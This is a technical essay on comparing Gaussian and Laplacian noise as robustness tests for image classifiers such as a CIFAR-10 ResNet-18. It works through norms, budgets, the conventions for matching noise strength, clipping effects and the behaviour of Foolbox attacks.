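# Laplacian and Gaussian noise as tests of a neural classifier's robustness at equal strength

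## Random noise as an attack, and how its strength is measured

An image classifier takes the brightness values of a picture and returns a label, such as "frog" or "truck". Its robustness is how well the label stays right when those values change a little. A simple way to measure robustness is to add random numbers to the values, run the classifier again and count how often the label is still right. The tester chooses the distribution and size of the random numbers, and both choices affect the score.

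*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, tests a ResNet-18 under both Gaussian and Laplacian noise. ResNet-18 is a widely used neural network, trained here in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Without noise, it labels 94.85% of the test images correctly. Under noise of strength 0.1, those correctly labelled images keep their label with an average probability of 44.2% if the noise is Gaussian and 43.24% if it is Laplacian. Whether these two scores are comparable depends on which quantity was set to 0.1, because Gaussian and Laplacian distributions have different width parameters, and setting both parameters to the same number gives noise of different sizes.

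### Norms and budgets

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the classifier receives a list of d = 3,072 numbers, which testers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The count d is the dimension of the input. A perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes, and to call it large or small one has to reduce it to a single number. Norms do this:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

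The L1 norm (p = 1) is the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 norm (p = 2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary length. As p grows without limit, the Lp norm approaches the largest absolute change, which is the L-infinity norm.

The relative size of two perturbations can depend heavily on the norm used to measure them. Adding 0.01 to each of a hundred values produces a change with an L1 norm of 1, an L2 norm of 0.1 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 produces a change for which all three norms equal 1. The two changes are the same size in L1, but the second is ten times as large as the first in L2.

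A budget is the number that limits or fixes the size of a perturbation, as measured by a particular norm. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, give 8/255 (about 0.031) in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 as the usual budgets on CIFAR images. After looking at a small set of sample images, they chose 25 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.01 in L-infinity for random changes that a viewer can hardly see. Most of the gap between 25 and 0.01 arises because L1 adds up the sizes of the changes to all 3,072 values in an image, while L-infinity takes only the largest. Spread evenly over those values, an L1 norm of 25 comes to about 0.008 per value.

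Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) point out in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* that rotating the coordinate axes preserves a vector's L2 norm but not its other norms. Unlike the L2 norm, the L1 norm therefore treats the pixel axes differently from other directions, which will matter for the shape of the noise.

### The two distributions

Both kinds of noise consist of one independent random number for each input value, centred on zero. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and for Laplacian noise with scale b, the density of a single number t is

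$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{2b}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|t|}{b}\Big).$$

The standard deviation of Laplacian noise is b√2, so its scale b is not equivalent to the Gaussian's σ. Laplacian noise also has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails, producing many tiny changes and a few large ones. When the two have equal standard deviations, about 8 of 3,072 Gaussian values lie more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with about 44 of 3,072 Laplacian values.

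A noise strength of 0.1 can refer to quite different quantities. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests a network design under Gaussian noise, scales pixels to between 0 and 1 and uses σ itself as the strength. Its nine strengths start at 0.08 and 0.12 and end at 1.20, so a σ of 0.1 is at the mild end, though it still changes a typical value by about 25 grey levels out of 255. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the Laplacian scale b is the noise level times the range of the data, so a level of 0.1 on pixels between 0 and 1 gives b = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.141. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, multiply σ by the standard deviation of each input feature, so a strength of 0.1 gives noise with a tenth of that feature's standard deviation. Foolbox, a software library of attacks, has noise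 attacks that fix the L2 norm of the whole noise vector. An L2 norm of 0.1 changes a typical value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.0018, which is less than half a grey level.

Noisy pixels can also fall outside the valid range. *ConwayNet* clips them, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This shrinks the noise that reaches the classifier. For example, a fully black pixel loses any negative noise. Foolbox has "clipping-aware" versions of its L2 noise attacks, which scale the noise so that it has the stated size after clipping.

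### Why each noise has its own norm

Testers associate Laplacian noise with the L1 norm and Gaussian noise with the L2 norm, for a reason that comes straight from the formulas. Since the d numbers are independent, the density of the whole noise vector is the product of d single-number densities, and multiplying exponentials adds up their exponents. The result is

$$p_{\text{Gauss}}(\delta)=\frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad p_{\text{Laplace}}(\delta)=\frac{1}{(2b)^{d}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{b}\Big).$$

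The Gaussian density depends on δ only through its L2 norm, so it is constant on any sphere centered at the origin. The Laplacian density depends only on the L1 norm, so it is constant on any L1 sphere, the set of vectors with the same L1 norm. An L1 sphere has corners, and its shape is a square standing on its tip in two dimensions and an octahedron in three.

One can therefore split the noise into a length and a direction. *$L_p$-norm spherical copulas* (2022) states that the two are independent whenever the density depends only on the Lp norm. Schechtman and Zinn, in *On the volume of the intersection of two $L_p^n$ balls*, prove the version that a tester needs. If one draws independent positive numbers with density proportional to exp(−t^p) and divides them all by their joint Lp norm, the resulting point is uniformly distributed over the positive part of the Lp sphere, whatever the norm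 was. Once each number receives a random sign, p = 1 gives the Laplacian case and p = 2 the Gaussian one. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Frame Representation* (2009) states the theorem for the whole sphere. Dividing by the norm cancels the width σ or b.

To test a classifier at an L1 budget of exactly 25, one can draw Laplacian noise, divide it by its L1 norm and multiply by 25. The same method works for an L2 budget, with Gaussian noise and the L2 norm. In high dimensions, the norm barely varies between draws, so the rescaling changes little. For example, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 5.54 ± 0.07.

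A tester doesn't have to pair Laplacian noise with L1 and Gaussian noise with L2. Foolbox has an attack that scales uniform noise to a fixed L2 size, and a tester could scale Laplacian noise the same way. The noise directions would then lean towards the pixel axes instead of being uniform on the L2 sphere, and a few values would account for more of the total change. The pairing also appears when noise is used as a defence. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), Laplacian noise inside the network scales with an L1 measure of sensitivity and Gaussian noise with an L2 measure, and this scaling yields the robustness guarantee.

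### Noise attacks and worst-case attacks

A noise attack adds random noise to an input without using any knowledge of the classifier. Software libraries call this an "attack", though the term is used loosely. A worst-case attack searches for a perturbation within the budget that causes an error, usually with the help of the classifier's gradients, which show how each input value pushes the output up or down. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, express the worst case as the largest loss that any perturbation within the budget can produce, averaged over inputs. A related measure is the distance to the boundary, which is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest change that alters the prediction.

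A network can score very differently under random noise and under a worst-case attack. The ResNet-18 that kept about 44% of its correct answers under Gaussian noise scores 0.0% in PRBench against 20 steps of projected gradient descent, a standard worst-case attack. Random draws rarely hit the directions in which a classifier is weak. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure. They also hold that testing a defence only against attacks not adapted to it is "of very limited utility". That seems right for security claims, and a good score under noise should not count as evidence that a classifier can withstand a determined attacker.

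People still run noise attacks, partly because many systems encounter noise in use. *RoHOI* (2025), a benchmark for models that detect people interacting with objects, includes Gaussian noise as a stand-in for sensor imperfections such as thermal noise and quantization errors. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also consider unsophisticated attackers, who use random noise because they can't carry out a more complex attack. The physical justification for Laplacian noise is weaker. Franceschi and colleagues link noise drawn from the L1 ball to sparse disturbances such as salt-and-pepper noise, where isolated pixels turn black or white. Laplacian noise only approximates this, since it alters every pixel at least slightly. Real sensor noise may also depend on the image, for instance by being stronger in dark regions, and neither distribution accounts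 for this in its plain form.

Random noise is also attractive because it requires little computation. Carlini and colleagues note that measuring average-case robustness often takes no more than averaging over a few hundred or a few thousand samples, whereas the exact worst case is usually intractable. Levene and Harris treat the network as a black box. They add Gaussian noise to the test inputs, record the error, repeat the draw many times, and report a bound that the error stays below with 95% probability. They repeat this for every σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 to produce a curve of error against noise.

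Noise attacks can also be used to check worst-case attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 draws of random noise "of the correct norm" on each example. If noise causes errors that the gradient search missed, the search was faulty, perhaps because the defence had made the gradients uninformative. For a defence with an L1 budget, the correct norm suggests Laplacian noise. Foolbox has several worst-case attacks for L1, but its Gaussian and uniform noise attacks come only in L2 and L-infinity versions. It has no Laplacian noise attack, so the tester would have to write one.

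### What the score counts

The plainest score is retained accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the classifier labels correctly after the noise is in. Probabilistic robustness starts from a single input. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it for a classifier f, an input x and a budget γ as

$$PR(x,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Pr(\cdot\mid x),\ |x-x'|\le\gamma}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=f(x)\}\big].$$

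The measure is the proportion of noisy copies x′ of x, drawn from the distribution Pr(·|x) and kept within the budget, whose label matches the label of x. Gaussian and Laplacian noise have no maximum value, so they must be altered to stay within an L-infinity budget, for instance by clamping each noise value to between −γ and γ. Clamping acts on the noise, whereas clipping acts on the noisy image.

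Zhao's formula compares the prediction after noise with the original prediction, whether or not the original was right. Zhang and colleagues compare it with the true label and average only over inputs the classifier got right without noise, because they don't consider sticking to a wrong answer a useful kind of robustness. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 images. After one draw of noise per image, it is still right on 600 of those 900. Of the other 100, 10 have become right by luck and 50 have kept their old wrong label. Retained accuracy, which counts all images that are right after noise, is 61%. Zhang and colleagues' PRBench score is 600 out of 900, or 66.7%, and the average of Zhao's measure is 65%. For the ResNet-18, the PRBench figures imply that about 41.9% of all test images are right both before and after Gaussian noise, and about 41.0% for Laplacian noise. Retained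 accuracy would be a little higher because it also includes images that become right by luck.

The definition leaves the assessor to choose the distribution Pr(·|x), which Zhao calls the "input model". Wang and colleagues say that the Gaussian and uniform distributions common in the literature are only illustrations, and that the assessor should justify a choice with evidence from the application, though they think this is often infeasible. A probabilistic robustness of 44% therefore describes a classifier under a particular distribution and budget.

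### Training against worst-case perturbations and against noise

Most defences in these comparisons are training methods. In adversarial training, each step runs a worst-case attack on the training images, then adjusts the network to reduce its loss on the perturbed images. The method is slow because it must repeat the attack as the network changes.

Noise training adds random noise to the training images instead of searching for a perturbation, and one draw per image is enough. Zhang and colleagues call it corruption training. They use uniform noise within an L-infinity budget by default, but also train networks on Gaussian and on Laplacian noise.

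## Four meanings of equal strength, worked out for a linear classifier

To compare Gaussian and Laplacian noise at equal strength, a tester has to choose whether to match the width parameter in the formula, the standard deviation, the L1 norm, or the number stated as the budget. On a CIFAR-10 image, these four conventions produce Laplacian noise of very different sizes. A linear classifier is simple enough that we can calculate how each convention affects the score.

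### The typical length of a noise vector

Both kinds of noise consist of d independent numbers, so the norms of the whole vector follow from averages over a single number. The L1 norm is d times the average absolute value of the noise. When d is large, the law of large numbers keeps that average close to its expected value, which is σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.798σ for Gaussian noise and b for Laplacian noise. The L2 norm works in the same way with squares. The expected square is σ² for Gaussian noise and 2b² for Laplacian noise, and one multiplies by d and takes the square root. The typical norms are therefore

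$$\text{Gaussian:}\quad \|\delta\|_1\approx 0.798\,\sigma d,\qquad \|\delta\|_2\approx \sigma\sqrt{d}$$

$$\text{Laplacian:}\quad \|\delta\|_1\approx b\,d,\qquad \|\delta\|_2\approx b\sqrt{2d}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has an L1 norm of about 245 and an L2 norm of about 5.54. Laplacian noise with b = 0.1 has an L1 norm of about 307 and an L2 norm of about 7.84. Individual draws differ from these values by about 2% or less.

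The L1 norm is about 44 times the L2 norm for Gaussian noise and about 39 times for Laplacian noise. For any list of 3,072 changes, this ratio lies between 1, when only one value changes, and 55.4, when all values change by the same amount. Laplacian noise has a lower ratio than Gaussian noise because a few large values contribute more of its L2 norm. Its ratio is still much closer to 55.4 than to 1, which is another reason to doubt it as a model of sparse disturbances.

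### Four ways to match the noise

Suppose that the Gaussian noise has σ = 0.1 and the tester wants Laplacian noise of equal strength.

Giving both formulas the same scale number, b = σ = 0.1, makes the L2 norm of the Laplacian noise √2 ≈ 1.41 times that of the Gaussian noise. This is easy to do by accident because the Python library NumPy uses the name "scale" for σ in its normal generator and for b in its Laplace generator.

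The standard deviations match when b = σ/√2 ≈ 0.0707, and the L2 norms are then both 5.54. The L1 norm is 217 for the Laplacian noise and 245 for the Gaussian, so the Laplacian noise changes pixels by 11% less on average.

To match the L1 norms, the tester sets b = 0.798σ ≈ 0.0798. Pixels then change by the same amount on average under both kinds of noise, but the Laplacian noise has an L2 norm of 6.25, or 1.13 times the Gaussian's.

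The last convention sets the L1 norm of the Laplacian noise equal to the L2 norm of the Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has an L2 norm of 5.54. For Laplacian noise over 3,072 values to have an L1 norm of 5.54, b must be 0.0018, less than half a grey level out of 255. The L2 norm of the Laplacian noise is then 0.14, about 39 times smaller than that of the Gaussian noise.

The factor of 39 is √(d/2), so it grows with the size of the image. It is about 20 for a grey-scale image of 28 × 28 pixels and about 274 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. At equal numbers, the L1 budget is tighter because a vector's L2 norm is never larger than its L1 norm. Every perturbation within an L1 budget of 5.54 is therefore also within an L2 budget of 5.54, but most perturbations within that L2 budget far exceed the L1 budget. If a classifier does better under Laplacian noise in a test that sets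 both budgets to the same number, the main reason is that it faced less noise.

Budgets in different norms can still be comparable if the numbers differ by about the right factor. Siedel and colleagues looked at sample images and chose budgets of 25 in L1 and 0.5 in L2. Laplacian noise with an L1 norm of 25 has an L2 norm of about 0.64, which is 1.28 times the L2 budget. Choosing by eye matched the two budgets much more closely than using the same number for both would have.

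Another way to avoid the factor is to average over the input values instead of summing over them. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), who introduced the *Foolbox* software library, used the mean squared and mean absolute distances. They also divided pixel values by the width of the valid range, so an image stored as 0 to 255 gives the same distance as one stored as 0 to 1. Laplacian noise has a mean absolute distance of b, and Gaussian noise has a root mean squared distance of σ, neither of which depends on d. Someone who wrongly treats these two averages as the same quantity sets b = σ and is off by a factor of 1.41 instead of 39.

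### What the noise does to a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses the label by the sign of the total:

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+c.$$

If a correctly classified input x has a positive total f(x), noise δ changes that total by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the matching noise value. The label flips if w·δ < −f(x). The L2 distance from x to the boundary is r = f(x)/‖w‖₂.

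Variances of independent numbers add, so w·δ has a standard deviation of s‖w‖₂, where s is the standard deviation of a single noise value. Dividing w·δ by ‖w‖₂ gives the distance the noise moves the input towards or away from the boundary. This distance has standard deviation s, and the label stays the same if the input moves less than r towards the boundary.

For Gaussian noise, this movement follows a normal distribution exactly, whatever the weights are. For Laplacian noise, it is a weighted sum of d Laplacian numbers. The central limit theorem says that a sum of many independent contributions is close to normal when no few of them dominate, so the movement is almost normal if many weights have a similar size. The probability of keeping the label is therefore

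$$P_{\text{Gauss}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),\qquad P_{\text{Laplace}}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{b\sqrt2}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z.

As an example, take an input at an L2 distance of 0.1 from the boundary, a classifier whose 3,072 weights are all of similar size, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. The input keeps its label with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%. The results for Laplacian noise depend on the convention:

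| Quantity held equal | Laplacian scale b | L1 norm | L2 norm | Probability of keeping the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise for reference, σ = 0.1 | – | 245 | 5.54 | 84.1% |
| Scale number | 0.1 | 307 | 7.84 | 76.0% |
| Standard deviation | 0.0707 | 217 | 5.54 | 84.1% |
| L1 norm | 0.0798 | 245 | 6.25 | 81.2% |
| Budget number | 0.0018 | 5.54 | 0.14 | practically 100% |

Depending on how equal strength is defined, Laplacian noise looks eight percentage points harder than Gaussian noise, equally hard, three points harder or harmless. The shape of the distribution has almost nothing to do with these differences. For example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.141 would also give 76.0% accuracy. For a linear classifier, matching the standard deviations removes the difference entirely, so any gap that remains in a test with matched standard deviations must come from something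 other than scale.

If all the weights are equal in size, the L1 budget in the last row is only just enough for a perturbation aimed straight at the boundary to reach it. The formula that Franceschi and colleagues give for the distance to a flat boundary gives an L1 distance of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 in this case. Random noise with the same L1 norm has no realistic chance of reaching the boundary, because all 3,072 of its signs would have to be right.

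Neither formula for the probability contains the dimension d, although the noise vector gets longer as d grows. In the example, the Gaussian noise vector is 55 times as long as the distance to the boundary, yet the label stays the same five times out of six. Nearly all of the noise is parallel to the boundary, and that part doesn't affect the label.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the Gaussian formula in the opposite direction. From the error rate μ under noise they calculate the distance to the boundary:

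$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

A linear classifier that makes an error on 1% of noise draws at σ = 0.1 has its boundary about 0.23 from the input. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector has a length of about 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions its length is 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. Ford and colleagues use this to explain why a classifier that rarely fails under random perturbations can fail under much smaller worst-case ones. In the trained networks they examined, most test inputs lie close to the relation that holds for a linear classifier.

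Confusing the conventions would make such an estimate wrong. Suppose a linear classifier fails on 1% of draws of Laplacian noise with b = 0.1, and the tester enters 0.1 as σ. The formula then gives a distance of 0.23 instead of the true 0.33. If the tester instead used Laplacian noise with an L1 norm of 5.54 and treated it as equal in strength to Gaussian noise with an L2 norm of 5.54, the estimated distance would be 39 times too large, and the classifier would look far more robust than it is.

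### When the shape of the noise matters

The argument from the central limit theorem fails if a few weights dominate. In the extreme case, only one weight is non-zero and the classifier looks at a single input value. All the other noise is irrelevant, and the movement towards the boundary is a single Laplacian number. With standard deviation s, the error rate at distance r is

$$\tfrac12\exp\!\left(-\sqrt2\,\frac{r}{s}\right).$$

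For an input one standard deviation from the decision boundary, the error rate is 12.2% with Laplacian noise and 15.9% with Gaussian noise. Laplacian noise has more values close to zero, so it causes fewer errors on inputs near the boundary. At three standard deviations, Laplacian noise causes more errors (0.72%, compared with about 0.13% for Gaussian noise) because its tails are heavier. The two error rates are equal, at about 4.6%, near 1.7 standard deviations. Beyond that distance, the ratio of Laplacian to Gaussian errors keeps growing, reaching about 55 at four standard deviations.

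Few real classifiers rely on one pixel, so it helps to know how quickly the difference disappears as more weights come in. A common measure of heavy tails is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution and 3 for a Laplacian one. For the weighted sum w·δ under Laplacian noise, it is

$$\frac{3}{n_{\text{eff}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^4}.$$

The quantity n_eff acts as an effective number of weights. It equals k if k weights have the same size and the rest are zero. The error rates at equal standard deviation are as follows:

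| Noise | Weights | Error rate at one standard deviation | Error rate at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | any | 15.9% | 0.135% |
| Laplacian | 3,072 equal | 15.9% | 0.135% |
| Laplacian | 100 equal | 15.8% | 0.145% |
| Laplacian | 10 equal | 15.3% | 0.226% |
| Laplacian | 1 | 12.2% | 0.718% |

With ten equal weights, most of the difference in error rates at one standard deviation disappears, but Laplacian noise still causes over one and a half times as many errors as Gaussian noise at three. With a hundred, a tester would have trouble noticing any difference. With 3,072, the two error rates at one standard deviation differ by about 0.002 percentage points, which would take billions of draws to detect. The tails are the last part of the distribution to become normal, so an effect of the noise's shape is easiest to find in rare errors.

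The number of non-zero weights can be misleading. If one weight contributes half the sum of squares and thousands of small ones share the rest, n_eff is only about 4, and Laplacian noise behaves much as it would with a few inputs.

Gaussian noise has the same density in every direction, so its effect depends only on the L2 distance to the boundary. The effect of Laplacian noise at a given L2 distance also depends on how the weights line up with the pixel axes. Two classifiers can therefore perform equally under Gaussian noise but differently under Laplacian noise of the same standard deviation.

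The choice of convention can even decide which noise is the harder test. If the classifier has only one non-zero weight, the input at distance 0.1 keeps its label under Gaussian noise with a probability of 84.1%, as before. Under Laplacian noise the probability is 81.6% at equal scale numbers, 87.8% at equal standard deviations and 85.7% at equal L1 norms. At equal L1 norms, Laplacian noise is the easier test with one weight, although it was the harder one with many weights for the same input distance and the same two noise distributions.

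These figures are for one input, whereas a test score averages over inputs at many distances from the decision boundary. Laplacian noise causes fewer errors on near inputs and more on distant ones, and these differences partly cancel out. If the inputs are spread evenly over all distances the noise can reach, the number of errors is proportional to the area under the curve of error rate against distance. For a single weight, that area is half the mean absolute value of the noise, or 0.399σ for Gaussian noise and 0.5b for Laplacian noise. Laplacian noise therefore causes about 11% fewer errors overall at equal standard deviations, and the same number at equal L1 norms.

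Matching the L1 norm is therefore justified only for a classifier that depends on very few inputs and a test set spread in this way. Image classifiers usually combine many pixels, so matching the standard deviation is the better default. I expect neither rule to hold exactly for a real network.

Laplacian noise also has larger extreme values than Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation. The largest of 3,072 values is typically about 3.7 standard deviations from zero for Gaussian noise and 6.1 for Laplacian noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, these come to roughly 95 and 155 grey levels out of 255. The 44 or so Laplacian values beyond three standard deviations contribute about a fifth of the squared L2 norm, whereas the 8 or so Gaussian ones contribute 3%. Matching the two by L-infinity norm would require cutting the Laplacian noise's standard deviation to about 0.6 of the Gaussian's,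 which would make the Laplacian noise the weaker of the two on a classifier with many similar weights.

### How software sets the strength

Testing software can fix the strength through σ or b, or by rescaling each draw to an exact norm.

The Gaussian and uniform noise attacks in the 2017 version of Foolbox used a line search to find the smallest noise that changed the label, instead of taking a strength as input. The result was a distance, and comparing results from different noise distributions still required choosing a distance measure. Rauber and colleagues therefore asked users to report the measure, as well as the Foolbox version number, since a new version could change the results.

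Foolbox is now at release 3.3.4, and its main noise attacks rescale each draw to the budget ε. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, write the scaling factor as

$$\eta=\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_p}.$$

Foolbox's current list of attacks also includes salt-and-pepper noise and a blend of the image with uniform noise. Foolbox increases the noise in both until the label changes. The list has no noise with a fixed L1 norm, Laplacian or otherwise.

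A tester who adds Laplacian noise to such a library has to choose the norm p in the formula. With p = 2, the Laplacian noise has the same L2 norm as the Gaussian noise, which amounts to matching their standard deviations. With p = 1, using the same budgets for both attacks gives noise of very different strength. Foolbox, for example, takes a list of budgets, and its introductory example has eight values from 0 to 1. If a user gives that list to an L2 Gaussian attack and an L1 Laplacian attack on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the Laplacian noise will be 39 times smaller.

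Such noise can be so small that it is lost when the image is saved. At an L1 budget of 1, the average change is about 0.08 of a grey level. If the program rounds each noisy value to the nearest of the 256 levels, only about 7 of the 3,072 values will differ from the original image. *ConwayNet* also reduces its noisy images to 256 levels, by rounding down, but this makes little difference because its weakest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 20 grey levels.

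### What clipping removes

The tester's chosen convention applies to the noise before clipping. Clipping removes negative noise from black pixels and positive noise from white pixels. If every pixel in an image were black or white, clipping mild noise would halve its squared L2 norm, reducing the L2 norm to about 71% of its intended value.

Clipping removes part of the noise from pixels near the ends of the range, and the amount differs between the two distributions. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a pixel has a value of 0.1, one standard deviation above black. Clipping then reduces the expected squared change to about 76% of its original value for Gaussian noise and 71% for Laplacian noise. For a pixel with a value of 0.3, clipping removes about 0.25% of the expected square for Gaussian noise and 3.8% for Laplacian noise, because rare large values contribute more of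 the Laplacian's expected square. Noise that had equal standard deviations before clipping is therefore slightly unequal afterwards.

Clipping has a much larger effect when the noise is strong. The highest setting in *ConwayNet* is σ = 1.20, which is more than the range from black to white. On an image of CIFAR-10 size, this corresponds to an L2 norm of about 66.5, while the largest possible distance between two valid images, one all black and the other all white, is 55.4. If the image is mid-grey throughout, clipping turns about two thirds of the values fully black or white and reduces the L2 norm to about 24.5. Laplacian noise with the same standard deviation would have a norm of about 22.9 after clipping. At the upper end of a curve of accuracy against σ, a large increase in σ therefore adds little to the noise that the classifier receives.

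Clipping also makes the noise on black pixels average above zero, because those pixels can only become brighter. With a standard deviation of 0.1, Gaussian noise brightens a black pixel by about 10 grey levels on average, and Laplacian noise by about 9.

For a linear classifier, the average shift can matter more than the random part of the noise. Suppose an image is entirely black and the classifier has 3,072 equal positive weights, so that it responds to overall brightness. The average brightening moves the image by about 2.2 in the direction of the weights, compared with a random movement of about 0.06. If the image were 0.1 from the boundary, the noise would change its label on almost every draw if the boundary lay towards brighter images, and on almost none if it lay towards darker ones. Few photographs are all black, and positive and negative weights mostly cancel the effect. But even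 if the weights have random signs, the shift is typically about 0.04, which is not negligible compared with a distance of 0.1. The formula with Φ assumes noise that averages zero, so it is safest for images with few very dark or very bright pixels.

Foolbox's clipping-aware attacks make up for the lost size by increasing η. That also causes more clipping, so the simple formula no longer works. The original Foolbox attacks found an approximate answer by binary search. The newer method, by Rauber and Bethge, is exact and relies on the fact that each pixel has a limited amount of room, equal to 1 − xᵢ if its noise is positive and xᵢ if it is negative. The size after clipping satisfies

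$$\big\|\operatorname{clip}(x+\eta\delta)-x\big\|_p^p=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\min\!\big(\eta^p|\delta_i|^p,\ \text{room}_i^p\big).$$

Each term increases linearly with η^p until its pixel reaches the limit of its range, then stays constant. The program sorts the pixels by the value of η at which they reach that limit, adds the slopes of the terms that are still increasing, and finds the segment on which the sum of the terms reaches ε^p.

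In an L1 example with three pixels, the pixel values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the noise is 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, and the budget is 0.6. The noise has an L1 norm of 0.4, so the simple formula gives η = 1.5 and changes of 0.3, −0.15 and 0.15. The first pixel can increase by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1, so clipping reduces the total absolute change from 0.6 to 0.4. The exact method gives η = 2.5. After clipping, the changes are 0.1, −0.25 and 0.25, and their absolute values add up to 0.6.

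Version 3.1.0 added the clipping-aware attacks, according to the changelog on PyUp, a site that tracks Python packages. The method works for any Lp norm with finite p, so it would also work for Laplacian noise with an L1 budget. Rauber and Bethge's printed code is for L2, and adapting it to another norm means replacing the squares and square roots.

The correction increases the noise on pixels in the middle of the range when the rest of the image is very dark or very bright, to make up for the noise that the dark or bright pixels can't absorb. If half the values in an image are black and the other half mid-grey, restoring the L2 norm of noise with σ = 0.1 raises the standard deviation on the grey half to about 0.115. The correction therefore gives every image noise with the same L2 norm, but σ varies from image to image. Without it, the test is weaker for images with many black and white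 pixels. The correction doesn't remove the average brightening of black pixels, and slightly increases it because it increases η.

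## Noise of different norms against a digit classifier and VGG-19

For a linear classifier with many weights of similar size, the damage from random noise depends only on the noise's standard deviation and the L2 distance to the decision boundary. Franceschi and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for noise from any Lp ball and a separate result for Gaussian noise. They extended both to classifiers with nearly flat boundaries, then tested them on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and on VGG-19, a deep image network from 2014.

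### A noise radius instead of an accuracy

Most noise attacks fix the strength of the noise and count the errors. Franceschi and colleagues fix the share of errors and look for the strength. They draw a random vector v from a distribution ν, multiply it by a number α, and define the noise radius of an input x as the smallest α at which a fraction ε of the draws changes the label g(x):

$$r_{\nu,\varepsilon}(x)=\min_{\alpha}\big\{|\alpha| : \mathbb{P}\{g(x+\alpha v)\neq g(x)\}\ge\varepsilon\big\}.$$

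Here ε is a probability. The budget is the radius, which is an output of the test rather than an input.

In the Lp version, v is uniform over the ball of vectors with an Lp norm of at most 1. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. With 3,072 input values, the average norm is 3,072/3,073 of the maximum. Noise from the L1 ball is therefore practically Laplacian noise rescaled to a fixed L1 norm, and noise from the L2 ball is practically Gaussian noise rescaled to a fixed L2 norm. The L-infinity ball gives independent uniform noise on each value. In the Gaussian version, the coordinates' variances add up to 1, so α is again roughly the L2 norm of the noise.

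### Why the weights cancel

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + c, the distance to the boundary in any Lp norm has a simple formula:

$$\|r_p^*(x)\|_p=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_{p'}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p'}=1.$$

In L1, p′ is infinite and the distance depends only on the largest absolute weight, because the smallest sufficient change alters only the most influential input value. In L-infinity, every input value can change by the maximum allowed amount, so the distance depends on the sum of the absolute weights.

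The main theorem compares the noise radius with this distance. For small enough ε,

$$\zeta_1(\varepsilon)\,d^{1/p}\,\frac{\|w\|_{p'}}{\|w\|_2}\;\le\;\frac{r_{p,\varepsilon}(x)}{\|r_p^*(x)\|_p}\;\le\;\zeta_2(\varepsilon)\,d^{1/p}\,\frac{\|w\|_{p'}}{\|w\|_2},$$

where ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on ε. Multiplying through by the distance cancels the p′ norm of the weights. What remains is

$$r_{p,\varepsilon}(x)\approx\zeta\,d^{1/p}\,\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}=\zeta\,d^{1/p}\,r,$$

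where r is the ordinary L2 distance to the boundary. Tolerance to L1 noise is therefore about d times this distance, tolerance to L2 noise about √d times, and tolerance to L-infinity noise about the distance itself. The norm of the noise enters only through a power of d, which is a change of units.

The constant ζ differs a little between norms. With many weights of similar size and ε = 1.5%, the normal distribution gives 0.33 for L1, 0.46 for L2 and 0.80 for L-infinity. A CIFAR-10 image at an L2 distance of 0.1 from the boundary would have a noise radius of 100 in L1, 2.55 in L2 and 0.080 in L-infinity. All three radii correspond to noise with a standard deviation of 0.046. The L1 radius is 39 times the L2 radius, which matches the conversion factor between the two budgets.

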